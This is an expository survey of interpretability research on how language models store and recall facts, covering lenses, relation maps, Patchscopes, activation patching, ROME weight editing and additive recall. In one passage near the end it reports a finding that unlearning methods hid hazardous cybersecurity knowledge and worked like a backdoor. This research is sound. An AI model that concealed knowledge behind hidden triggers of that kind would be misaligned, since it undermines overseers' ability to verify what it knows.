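Rohweder and colleagues argue that much of the difference in how well relation maps work across relations comes from the subjects, not from how linear the relations are. They built an "entity lens", which averages Jacobians over subjects of one type, such as countries, in the prompt "{} is known for", with each name in place of the braces. This lens contains no information about the relation. They checked how highly it ranked the model's answers for each of 28 relations. The ranks correlated with the success of the relation maps at 0.74, where 1 would be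 perfect. In six other models, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.69, and in Qwen3-8B the plain logit lens predicted success better, at 0.79. A relation map therefore seems to work best when the model readily associates the subject with the answer, whatever the relation. Training data may partly explain this. They cite earlier findings that the maps work better when subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, and in OLMo the correlation with such co-occurrence was 0.46.

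The number of possible answers also matters. Maps for the gender of a name did better than the entity lens predicted, and maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs did worse. With only two genders, a map can be right without much information about the particular name. For universities, a map can be right by producing only the word "University", which was the model's first token for 54 of 91 people.

Another experiment combined terms from two maps. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the map for capitals gave the capital 12 times. When the researchers replaced its subject-dependent term with the one from the map for largest cities, it still gave 12 capitals. The anchor alone gave none. In this small sample, the anchor determined the relation, and the other term carried information about the country that worked for both relations.

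### Putting a state into another prompt

The methods so far return one token at a time. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) can return whole phrases, because it inserts the state into a second run of a model and has the model generate text. It describes each reading by a source and a target. The source is the prompt, position, model and layer the state comes from. The target is the prompt, position, model and layer where the state is inserted, possibly after a transformation. Agarwal copied states between prompts in the same way, but he did it to find where information was, not to put a vector into words.

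Patchscopes inserts a state from a source model into a target model, which then puts the state's content into words. The target model typically runs on an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is", with the state in place of a name. The logit lens is the special case in which the state goes straight into the last layer of the same model, and the tuned lens adds a learned transformation. Patchscopes needs no training if the source and target are the same model, but for two different models researchers must first train a map between their activations. The target prompt determines what the model describes, so a poor prompt can miss information that the state contains.

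### One state, six results

Suppose a model reads "Aníbal Ponce was a citizen of", and a researcher takes the state at "Ponce" from a middle layer. The last column below is a prediction, not a measurement, of what each method returns if the model knows that Ponce was an Argentine psychologist.

| Method | What it needs | What it can return | At "Ponce" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Only the model | Any token | Likely next words, perhaps mixed with associated ones |
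| Tuned lens | A trained matrix and offset per layer | Any token | "was" |
| Jacobian lens | Slopes averaged over 1,000 prompts | Any token | "Argentina", "psychology" and other words he evokes |
| Relation map | Eight solved examples per relation | Any token | "Argentina" from the citizenship map, "psychologist" from the one for occupations |
| Patchscopes | A target prompt | Text of any length | A phrase that completes the target prompt |
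| Centroid decoding | Several labelled states per answer | A name on the candidate list | "Argentina", if it is on the list |

Only the tuned lens aims to predict the next token at this position, so "was" is the right result for it. The relation map translates the subject, so the same state gives a different word for each relation. The centroid decoder would need centroids from this position, but Rana's come from the end of the prompt. If the decoder's list contained only sports, it could only return a sport.

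The token after "of" is the country, so the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses should all return "Argentina" when applied at "of" late in the network. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence of a stored fact when the state comes from just before the answer.

If most subjects share an answer, even a method that can return any token may score highly without reading anything from the state. In one of Rohweder and colleagues' tests, the model was asked for the native language of 100 people and answered "French" for at least 65 of them. A method that always returned "French" would have matched the model's answer for all of those people.

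### Whose knowledge a description contains

When a model describes an activation, the facts in the description may come from that model rather than from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this for Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). LIT gives one model another model's activations from all positions of a prompt at one layer, and fine-tunes it to answer questions about them.

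They began with a benchmark from earlier work, in which the describing model names, for instance, a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary model the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method has read the first model's knowledge.

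The describing model might still recover the input text from the activations and then answer from memory. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. With the activations of a whole layer, this procedure did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. For currencies, it scored 79% to 82%, compared with 79% for LIT. The result shows only that LIT could work this way.

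In the strongest test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people, then asked the describing model, which had not been trained on them, about the first model's activations. When the details fitted the names, as with a typical national dish, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. But a model that had not been trained on the biographies got 36% from the names alone. After the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT scored 8% or less on favourite foods, drinks, music, sports and board games. The describing model's answers matched the original, stereotypical details better than the shuffled ones that the first model had learned. When the details were made up as well as the people, Patchscopes and LIT scored zero on every question.

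The activations did contain the information. In a follow-up with more invented people and at most ten possible answers per question, a simple linear probe was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. LIT and Patchscopes still scored zero, even though the researchers had also trained LIT's describing model on invented biographies of this kind. The comparison favours the probe, which only had to choose from a list, while the other two had to write out the answer. But choosing from a list also makes a probe or centroid decoder easier to trust here, because it has no knowledge of its own about Ponce and cannot substitute a remembered fact for one missing from the activations, although it can still use clues in his name.

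### Vectors that decode to nonsense

Researchers sometimes apply the logit lens to a fact vector itself and get unrelated word fragments. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why this is poor evidence that a vector contains no information. The paper covers function vectors for tasks such as naming capitals or forming plurals. Each vector is the average state after correct worked examples minus the average state after incorrect ones.

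Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight phrasings, and he tested a vector built from one phrasing on each of the others, for a total of 4,032 pairs across all tasks and models. He also used the logit lens to check whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens at any layer of the model without the vector. He expected to find tasks where the lens could read the answer but the vector failed to produce it. This happened in only 3 of 72 combinations of task and model, while in 10 the vector worked and the lens failed. Nadaf calls this second pattern universal because steering with the vector was more accurate than the lens everywhere, but under his own 10% thresholds for both tests, it occurred in only those 10 combinations.

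The function vectors themselves gave incoherent lists of tokens when passed through the unembedding, even when adding them produced the right answer over 90% of the time. In Llama and Gemma, adding a successful vector also barely changed what the logit lens decoded from the intermediate states. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers.

This is likely, given how function vectors are built. A vector for capitals averages over many countries, so it should not represent any particular capital. Fact vectors for one country might decode better, but Nadaf did not test them. The function vectors also worked best in layers 2 to 8, where the logit lens is least reliable, and even the Jacobian lens returned mostly noise in the early layers of Claude. A function vector is also a difference between two averages, while the lens is designed to read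 a complete state.

A fact vector that the logit lens decodes to nonsense may be an instruction to later layers, or it may use coordinates that the lens can't read. It may also contain nothing useful, since a random vector decodes to nonsense too. Adding the vector to a state and checking the model's answers can distinguish these cases.

### Whether a vector has one correct reading

Belrose and colleagues rank the tuned lens above the logit lens because they judge a lens by how closely its readings match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues rank it below because they want a lens to show the steps that lead to that output. Both rankings can be right. For example, when Claude worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, a lens that returned "edly" at every layer would have matched the final output perfectly but shown none of the arithmetic.

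One could also read a state by cutting its position off from all the others, running it through the remaining layers alone, and taking the output token as its meaning. This procedure needs no training text, target prompt or second model, so everyone who applied it to the same state would get the same result. But later layers normally bring in information from other positions, so the procedure measures what the model would do under unusual conditions. It also gives only one token for the state at "Ponce", although attention heads could extract both his country and his profession from it.

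Rohweder and colleagues provide evidence that the choice of comparison group changes the reading. One version of their entity lens subtracts the model's states for other people to bring out what is distinctive about a person. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the comparison group was eight people who didn't speak French, and 665 when it was eight French speakers. For speakers of other languages, the French group gave the best results. Both readings are valid, because being French distinguishes a person from Spaniards but not from other French people. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that no comparison group can be neutral for every relation.

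This makes it doubtful that a vector has one correct reading independent of any question, but some readings can still be better than others. If the citizenship map returns "Chile" for Ponce and the model answers "Argentina" when asked, the map has mispredicted the model's answer. No comparable check exists for the claim that a vector simply means "Argentina".

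## Tests of whether the model uses the vector

A decoder can label a vector correctly even if the model never uses that vector. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the vector during a run. If the vector carries a fact, then adding it, removing it or exchanging it for another should change the answers that depend on that fact and no others. Removal is the least conclusive when it has no effect, because the model can often retrieve the fact in another way. Most of the evidence therefore comes from adding and exchanging vectors.

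Suppose a researcher inserts a vector for Chilean citizenship at "Ponce" and the model then answers "Chile" when asked for Ponce's country. This change proves little without controls. Four further tests would help explain why the answer changed.

| Control | Result if the vector carries citizenship | Alternative it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A random vector of the same length | Still "Argentina" | Any push of that size changes the answer |
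| A vector for Peruvian citizenship | "Peru" | The vector only dislodges the old answer |
| A question about Ponce's profession | Still "psychologist" | The vector promotes "Chile" whatever the question |
| A question about the capital of his country | "Santiago" | The vector only produces the country's name |

Few studies include all four. Rana, for example, moved activations between answer centroids and included the first two controls, but did not ask a question that required reasoning from the new country.

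### Adding a relation

The idea that one vector can express a relation is older than transformers. With word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector, researchers could get from many countries to their capitals by adding the same vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the same arithmetic in GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers.

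The researchers gave the model one solved example, asked it for the capital of Poland, and read the state at the last position with the logit lens. The top token was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The output of the MLP in layer 19 caused this change, so they saved that output and inserted it into prompts unrelated to capitals. One was "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", where the pattern leads the model to predict "China". When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the top token became "Beijing".

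A two-dimensional example shows how a vector taken from a question about Poland can produce "Beijing". Let the output vectors be (1, −1) for "Poland", (1, 1) for "Warsaw", (−1, −1) for "China" and (−1, 1) for "Beijing". The first coordinate separates the two countries, and the second separates countries from cities. The state (2, −1) scores 3 for "Poland" and 1 for "Warsaw". Adding (0, 3) gives (2, 2), which scores 0 for "Poland" and 4 for "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the Chinese state (−2, −1) gives (−2, 2), which scores highest for "Beijing", at 4. The added vector is a relation vector and contains neither city. It works only because the state already identifies the country and the output vectors of a country and its capital share a component, here the first coordinate.

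In GPT2-Medium this was only partly true. On prompts about countries, the right capital's average rank rose from about 10th to 3rd, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases. A vector for capitalising words put the right token first 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense did so 7.8% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues mostly compared these results with the unmodified model, so it is unclear how much any other vector in the same layers would have changed the output. Their best control was to reverse the sign of the capitalisation vector. With the MLP outputs removed from the last third of the network, the model was right on 4.5% of prompts that called for a capital letter. Putting the capitalisation vector in their place raised this to 29.5%, while the reversed vector lowered it to 0%. The two vectors have the same length, so the size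 of the change can't explain the difference. They did not run this control for capital cities.

The mechanism seems to apply only when the model has to supply something that the prompt doesn't contain. When the prompt already stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" became the top token without "Poland" appearing first. Removing MLP layers also affected the two kinds of task differently. When the researchers removed 24 MLP layers from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, its accuracy fell by 73%, to 1%, on a task that required capitalising a colour word, but by only 17% when it could copy the word unchanged. This is evidence that later MLP layers matter for recall, but because the researchers removed whole layers, it doesn't show that the model needs one particular vector.

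The same simple arithmetic worked well for capital letters in GPT-J but only weakly for capital cities, an early example of how unreliable steering can be across models.

### Exchanging subject, relation and object

Wang and Xu compared recall to a function and tested this comparison in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. If the comparison holds, swapping the subject should leave the relation intact, and swapping the relation should leave the subject intact.

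The first step was to locate the subject, relation and object with a version of Meng and colleagues' noise experiment, adding noise to the subject's tokens, the relation's tokens or both. The states that mattered for the subject and the relation were almost entirely at their own tokens, in early to middle layers, while those that mattered for the object were at the last token, in middle to late layers.

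In the exchange experiment, the model might read a prompt asking for Poland's capital, with its states at "Poland" replaced by the states at "France" from a prompt about France's currency. The model should then answer "Paris", which is not the answer to either prompt. To exchange the relation, the researchers could insert the states at "capital" from a question about Japan into the question about France's currency, and the right answer would again be "Paris". The accuracies below cover six relations, including capitals, company headquarters and the colours of fruit, in two phrasings.

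| Part exchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Subject | 92.4% to 97.3% |
| Relation | 92.3% to 94.9% |
| Subject and relation | 88.5% to 92.7% |
| Object | 99.1% to 100% |

The results for the subject and the relation are the informative ones because they show that the inserted states did not simply bring the other prompt's answer with them. If they had, the model would have said "euro" in the first example and "Tokyo" in the second. One of the phrasings puts the subject before the relation, so the states at "capital" could have contained information about Japan. Exchanging them still worked at least 93% of the time, so they evidently carried the relation without much of the original subject.

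The result for the object was almost bound to be high, because Wang and Xu define the object's states as those at the last position from layer 15 to the final layer, where the state directly determines the next token. A similar doubt applies to the subject, because replacing its states from the first layer onwards is close to typing a different name into the prompt. The experiment shows that the model keeps subject and relation separable until it combines them, but not that a single vector for Argentina takes part in recalling Ponce's country. Wang and Xu also kept only facts that the model answered correctly in both phrasings (168 of 253 capitals for Llama 2) and scored only the first token.

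A further experiment tested a less direct effect of the vector. The prompt first stated a false fact, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and then asked about it in different words. Across 3,000 made-up facts, the statement alone made the new object more probable than the old one in 14% to 19% of cases. When the researchers replaced the late-layer states just before the object in the statement with a vector for the new object, the figure rose to between 66% and 69%. They left the question untouched, so the vector could affect the answer only through the earlier sentence. However, the prompt still contained the false statement, and no question required the model to draw a conclusion from it.

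### Writing supplied facts into a model

The most thorough controls come from *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector*, which appeared in October 2026. The study passes facts from one model to another as vectors. A sending model reads descriptions of two objects and chooses words such as "red" and "sweet" from a fixed list. The receiving model never sees these words. Its prompt contains the names of the objects, each followed by four placeholders filled with "unknown", and the researchers add a direction for each chosen word to the state at one placeholder:

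$$h' = h_{\text{neutral}} + d_{\text{word}}$$

The directions are the twelve-context averages described earlier, computed separately for each receiving model. The researchers add them once, a fifth of the way through the network, and then ask the model a question.

Suppose candy A is red and sweet and candy B is blue and sour. In a second version of the scene, the candies swap colours but keep their tastes. The model answers one question about colour and one about taste in each version, and a scene counts as a success only if all four answers are right. A vector that only made "red" more probable would fail, since both versions contain the same words. The model must attach each colour to the right candy, change its answer about colour and keep its answer about taste.

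In 25 pairings of different sending and receiving models, success on 572 new scenes ranged from 72.0% to 98.3%. The two largest receivers, each with 27 billion parameters, did about as well as when they read the words as text. As a control, the researchers gave each word another word's direction, keeping the size of the change the same, and success fell to 4.4% or less. This is a more demanding comparison than a random vector because the model can also read the wrong direction. In one receiver, the wrong directions left only about 12% of answers in a usable format, so part of its drop was general disruption. Four other receivers failed the scenes even though at least 95% of their answers were usable.

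Another test separates producing a word from using it. To predict which layers would work, the researchers first asked the receiver to repeat the word they had written into its states. One model, GLM-4-9B, could do this at every depth they tried, including depths where it failed the scenes. They then asked which object had which word, and the answers correctly predicted success or failure in all 45 held-out combinations of model and depth. So a model's ability to write "red" after an intervention is poor evidence that it can use the fact that the candy is red.

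A usable vector can also fail a test because of the layer chosen. Qwen3.5-9B reached 93.4% with the early intervention but 4.9% when the researchers wrote the same facts into three layers near the middle. No receiver succeeded at 80% depth. Further tests on four models indicated that the facts must be present in lower layers for later tokens to use them, and a late intervention leaves the placeholders unchanged in those layers. Rana's moves succeeded in late layers, consistent with this explanation, because he made them at the last position, from which the model generates its reply.

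The study also included questions that require reasoning. For example, the sending model read that an invented object called QUVO was at Meteora, and the receiver had to say which object was in Greece. Four receivers got all four answers right in 23.9% to 64.0% of scenes, compared with at most 5.0% on average with the wrong directions. The vector for Meteora therefore let these models use what they had learned in training about where Meteora is. But they scored 87.1% to 97.2% when they read the message as text, so the vectors replaced text much less well for these longer names than for colours and tastes.

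However, the researchers supplied the facts about the objects. No model learned in training that candy A is red or that QUVO is at Meteora. The results show that a model can use facts written into its states, but not that it recalls Ponce's country through such a vector. The directions also represent attributes rather than whole associations, since the direction for "red" doesn't identify a candy and the position where it is added supplies the link. For one-token words, adding the difference between two input vectors at the very start worked at least as well, and this amounts to typing the word. Early writing may therefore be little more than a way to give a model words without putting them in the prompt.

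### Pointers and contents

A vector that makes a model change its answer to "Argentina" may be a content vector, which represents Argentina itself, or a pointer, which contains nothing about Argentina but directs later layers to the answer's location. Both produce the same answer in the prompt the vector came from. To tell them apart, a researcher has to move the vector to a prompt where they would produce different answers.

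*The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, also from October 2026, did this with lists of four facts. One list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". The researchers recorded how the state at the last position changes when the question switches from the first fact in a list to the second, and averaged this change over many other lists. They then asked the model what Petra eats and added the average change to the state. If the average change acts as a pointer to the second fact, the model should answer "amaranth", even if that food appears in none of the lists used to compute the average.

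Across all possible switches between four facts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer the pointer predicts in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length produced that answer in at most 0.01% of cases. Adding the exact change for the same list worked 91.9% of the time in Llama, so a wrong position or layer does not explain its modest result.

The vector follows the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. With lists like this, a vector chosen by the order of facts gave the predicted answer in 65.3% of cases for Qwen, while one chosen by the order of names never did.

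When a whole state was copied from one list into another, as described earlier, Qwen gave the answer expected from a pointer in 80.9% of cases, Gemma in 72.0% and Llama in 51.3%. When the copied state came from a question about the same position as the receiving question, the models gave those answers in only 1.7% to 13.9% of cases, so copying alone doesn't explain them. The models rarely gave the complete answer from the list the state came from.

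The state at a given position can hold a pointer at one layer and content soon afterwards. In Gemma, the average change gave the predicted answer in 44.3% of cases at layer 22 and in none at layer 23. At layer 23, a copied state instead made the model begin with the first word of the original list's answer in 67.0% of cases. Some replies combined answers from the two lists, such as "baked apple crumble", which took "baked" from the original list and "apple crumble" from the receiving list.

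This matters for centroid decoding because we can't tell from a centroid's label which kind of vector it is. If every training prompt with the answer Argentina asked about the second fact in a list, the centroid labelled "Argentina" could represent "second fact". It would decode other prompts with the same arrangement correctly and fail when the arrangement changed. Rana's questions contain no lists, so a pointer to a fact's place in a list can't explain his results. The relation vector of Merullo and colleagues is closer to a pointer, since it selects the kind of information while the new prompt supplies the country.

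### Interventions through an idle direction

All these tests assume that an intervention works through something the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can fail when researchers exchange only one direction of an activation, a method called subspace patching. For a direction *v* of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

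$$h_B' = h_B + \big(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\big)\,v$$

Everything at right angles to *v* stays as it was in B.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second is always zero in normal use, although increasing it would make later layers produce "Paris". A prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives (2, 0) and one about the Colosseum gives (−2, 0). Neither activation affects the answer, which the model gets from somewhere else. Swapping either coordinate between the prompts changes nothing, because the first has no effect on later layers and the second is zero in both prompts.

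The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 has a dot product of √2 with the Eiffel Tower's activation and −√2 with the Colosseum's, so the patch adds 2√2 times the direction, or (2, 2). The Colosseum's activation becomes (0, 2), and the model answers "Paris". The patch is nonzero only because the prompts differ in the ignored coordinate, but it changes the answer by moving the idle coordinate from 0 to 2. A researcher who saw only the changed answer might conclude that the diagonal direction stores the landmark's city.

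MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer has 3,072 internal activations but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the internal activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They used optimisation to find a direction along which an intervention would make the model favour John instead, once inside the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of Mary's lead over John each intervention removed. A value above 100% means that John is ahead on average.

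| Intervention | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Patch along the direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same, after removing its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Exchange the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction inside the MLP lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that has no effect on the MLP's output, and exchanging the whole activation made the model slightly more likely to choose Mary. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. For that direction, they removed the part that has no effect on the attention heads responsible for choosing the name, because every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component. They even found a more effective direction inside the MLP after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They saw the same pattern with facts, where directions that changed "Paris" to "Rome"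 stopped working once the part with no effect was removed. Some edits to a model's weights can work in the same way.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so an ignored part doesn't indicate a problem. Their example is a small network from the original paper that turns a number *x* into three internal values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as the one that genuinely carries *x*. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. But removing the ignored part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the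 value that genuinely carries *x*.

This calculation holds only if the remainder is left shorter than length 1. According to the reply, rescaling should make the loss larger, but stretching the remainder to length 1 restores the output to 5. Rescaling still doesn't make the test reliable in this network, because the misleading diagonal direction leaves a remainder along the same line and also passes. Because the network has only one output, it can't be used to check whether the test separates real carriers from misleading ones.

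Wu and colleagues also note that the direction inside the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without changing the prediction alone, since several components contribute to it. Wu and colleagues' objection is weaker for the experiments Makelov and colleagues ran on facts, where the patches did change the answer. The general point about ignored directions is sound, but it doesn't explain why exchanging a whole activation has almost no effect when exchanging one direction within it has a large one. One possible explanation is that the activation contains two real signals that normally cancel each other, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such a pair.

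The problem is most serious for directions that optimisation finds inside an MLP layer. It doesn't directly affect the exchanges of Wang and Xu or the copied states in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, because both replace whole states. Differences between averages are also safer when researchers add them at their natural size. In the two-coordinate example, the averages for the two landmarks differ by (4, 0), and adding that difference leaves the idle coordinate at zero. *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* adds differences of this kind to the residual stream.

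Optimised fact vectors have no such protection, even in the residual stream, because the search selects them only by their effect on the output. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues had to enlarge many times over raise a similar concern, since a direction can be idle at natural sizes and affect the output only when enlarged. The usual controls may not reveal the problem. A random vector would probably miss the idle direction, and a second search could find a vector that produces "Peru" as easily as one that produces "Chile". Asking for the capital of Ponce's country would expose a vector that acts only on the final word, but not one that uses an idle direction to change the country earlier in the computation.

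## Whether a fact vector shows where a fact is stored

The argument that a fact vector is a stored fact has three premises. A decoder can read the vector, for example as "Argentina". The model uses the vector, since changing it changes the answer about Ponce's country. And the vector comes from the model's weights, since the question never mentions Argentina. The conclusion is that the vector is the stored fact, or at least that the model stores the fact in the layer where the vector appears.

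The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. Weights produce every activation, so the third premise can't separate a stored fact from anything else the model computes. A calculator that shows 391 after someone enters 17 × 23 has computed the number without having stored it. A language model might produce a vector for Argentina because its weights associate Spanish surnames with Argentina, even if they contain nothing about Ponce himself. If a researcher can rule out such guesses, the premises show that the weights contain the fact, but not which weights, because the state at one layer is a sum of what all the earlier layers have added.

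The last step therefore requires evidence about the weights. Ideally, researchers would find weights they could change to alter only this fact, and explain how those weights link Ponce to Argentina.

### Keys, values and ROME

In the best-known attempt, from 2022, Meng and colleagues treated the whole second matrix of an MLP layer as one memory. The key-value account instead gives each neuron its own key and value. In Meng and colleagues' version, the first half of the layer turns the incoming state into a vector *k*, the key, and the second matrix *W* turns the key into an output *v*, the value. The matrix stores a list of pairs if $Wk_i$ is close to $v_i$ for every pair $(k_i, v_i)$. Each pair can be spread over all the entries of *W*, so no pair needs its own neuron.

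They chose MLP layers because of the earlier causal tracing experiment, in which they added noise to the subject and then restored one state at a time. Restoring a state shows only that it carries useful information, which any earlier component could have put there. So they also restored a state at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect on the answer, while the effect of states in higher layers hardly depended on the MLPs. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no such contrast. Middle MLP layers therefore seem to turn the subject's state into something that later layers depend on.

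However, tracing adds noise only to the subject's tokens, so the information about the relation is intact in every run. It therefore can't find weights that help produce "Seattle" by responding to "is in downtown".

Meng and colleagues hypothesised that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. They tested this by using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to write new facts into a single layer, for instance to make GPT-2 XL output that the Space Needle is in Paris.

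ROME first computes a key for the subject. It has the model generate 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, puts the subject's name after each, and averages the layer's keys at the last token of the name. The average identifies the Space Needle whatever text comes before the name, and contains nothing specific to location.

The value comes from a search like those for the optimised fact vectors described earlier. The search finds an output of the MLP layer, at the subject's last token, that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". It also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model doesn't start treating the landmark as something else. The result, $v_*$, is a fact vector, and the weights are still unchanged at this point.

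The last step changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here *C* measures how strongly the layer's keys point in each direction over Wikipedia text, and how their components vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the change along directions that many other keys share. Substituting $k_*$ into the first equation gives exactly $v_*$.

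Suppose that *C* leaves vectors unchanged and that *W* turns Ponce's key, (1, 0), into (5, 2), the Argentine average from the graph-paper example. *W* turns a Chilean's key, (0, 1), into (2, 5). To make Ponce Chilean, ROME sets Λ to (2, 5) − (5, 2) = (−3, 3). Ponce's key now produces (2, 5), and the Chilean's output stays the same because the two keys are at right angles. But the more another person's key overlaps with Ponce's, the more the edit unintentionally changes that person's output. If a third person's key is (0.6, 0.8), their output changes by 0.6 times Λ, or (−1.8, 1.8).

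On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer to reworded questions 21.3% of the time before editing and 88.1% after editing with ROME. An editor trained on data from the same benchmark reached 90.0%. Meng and colleagues considered this test too easy, partly because its check for damage to unrelated facts detected almost none. They built a harder dataset of false facts to which the model initially assigned very low probability. They report that on this dataset ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and didn't affect other subjects, while the other methods failed at one or the other.

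### What a successful edit shows

Researchers who edit a layer put the new association there, but training may have stored the old one elsewhere. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported a result that made the connection between the two locations look weak. They compared tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. Tracing gave no useful guidance on which MLP layer to edit when replacing a stored fact with a new one. In one variant of the task, tracing results did relate to edit success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

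Tracing may still identify the right layers despite this result. If any middle layer can hold any fact, as Meng and colleagues proposed, an edit can write "Paris" into a layer that never held "Seattle". But in that case, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the old fact.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in a comment on *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) that nobody can locate a fact by optimising a model's behaviour, since the optimisation may add a new fact in one layer that cancels the old one in another. He describes ROME as adding "louder facts that drown out the old ones", perhaps while also suppressing the old ones. Suppose the model's weights give "Argentina" a score of 6 and "Chile" a score of 2. Adding 7 to "Chile" or removing the 6 from "Argentina" would make the model answer "Chile", but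 only the second edit would change the stored fact.

Most of this dispute concerns models from 2019 to 2021, and the claim that MLP layers matter for recall no longer depends on ROME. The difference between removing a fact and overriding it is still important. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. It took publicly available models that were meant to lose hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and compared each neuron before and after unlearning. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the ones that generalised seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. These methods retrain a model on whole bodies of text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a single edit. It does show that a wrong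 answer after a weight change is weak evidence that the change reached the stored fact.

### Recall as a sum

Looking for a single place where a fact is stored may be a mistake, even when no editing is involved. Chughtai and colleagues found that some heads in Pythia respond to the subject and others to the relation, and they describe these heads as part of additive recall. By their definition, recall is additive when several components each raise the score of the right answer, these components favour noticeably different sets of tokens, and their sum favours the right answer even where a single component favours another.

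A made-up example for Ponce's citizenship satisfies all three:

| Component | "Argentina" | "Chile" | "psychology" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Heads that read the relation | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Heads that read both | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MLP layers at the last position | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 6.5 | 4 | 3 |

The first group favours "psychology" and the second "Chile", yet the sum clearly favours "Argentina".

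To measure real contributions, Chughtai and colleagues applied the logit lens to each component's output separately, which gives the number of points the component adds directly to each token's score. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they could also split its contribution by source token. They called a head a subject head if, averaged over many prompts, more than ten times as much of its contribution came from the subject's tokens as from the relation's tokens. Relation heads had the opposite ratio, and heads in between counted as mixed. One subject head promoted "basketball" but no other sport, while one relation head promoted both sports and countries.

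The relation heads show how a component can matter for a fact without storing it. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the most important relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance did not fall on average, so these heads carried little information about each prompt's subject. They still raised the right answer's score, along with the scores of many wrong answers. Damaging the weights of such a head might therefore make the model get Ponce's country wrong, even though the head stored nothing about Ponce.

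The evidence has limits. Chughtai and colleagues counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens, though it usually came first. They also measured only direct effects on the output, which leaves out components that affect it through later ones. Additive recall makes it unlikely that one vector at the last position is the whole fact, but it concerns how the answer gets from the subject to the output, so the information about the subject could still have come from a small set of weights in earlier layers.

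### Looking up athletes' sports

Nanda and colleagues looked for those weights. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 32 layers, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Each prompt gave one solved example about golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, and the researchers kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The threshold matters because a model guessing at random would name the right sport for about a third of the athletes it didn't know.

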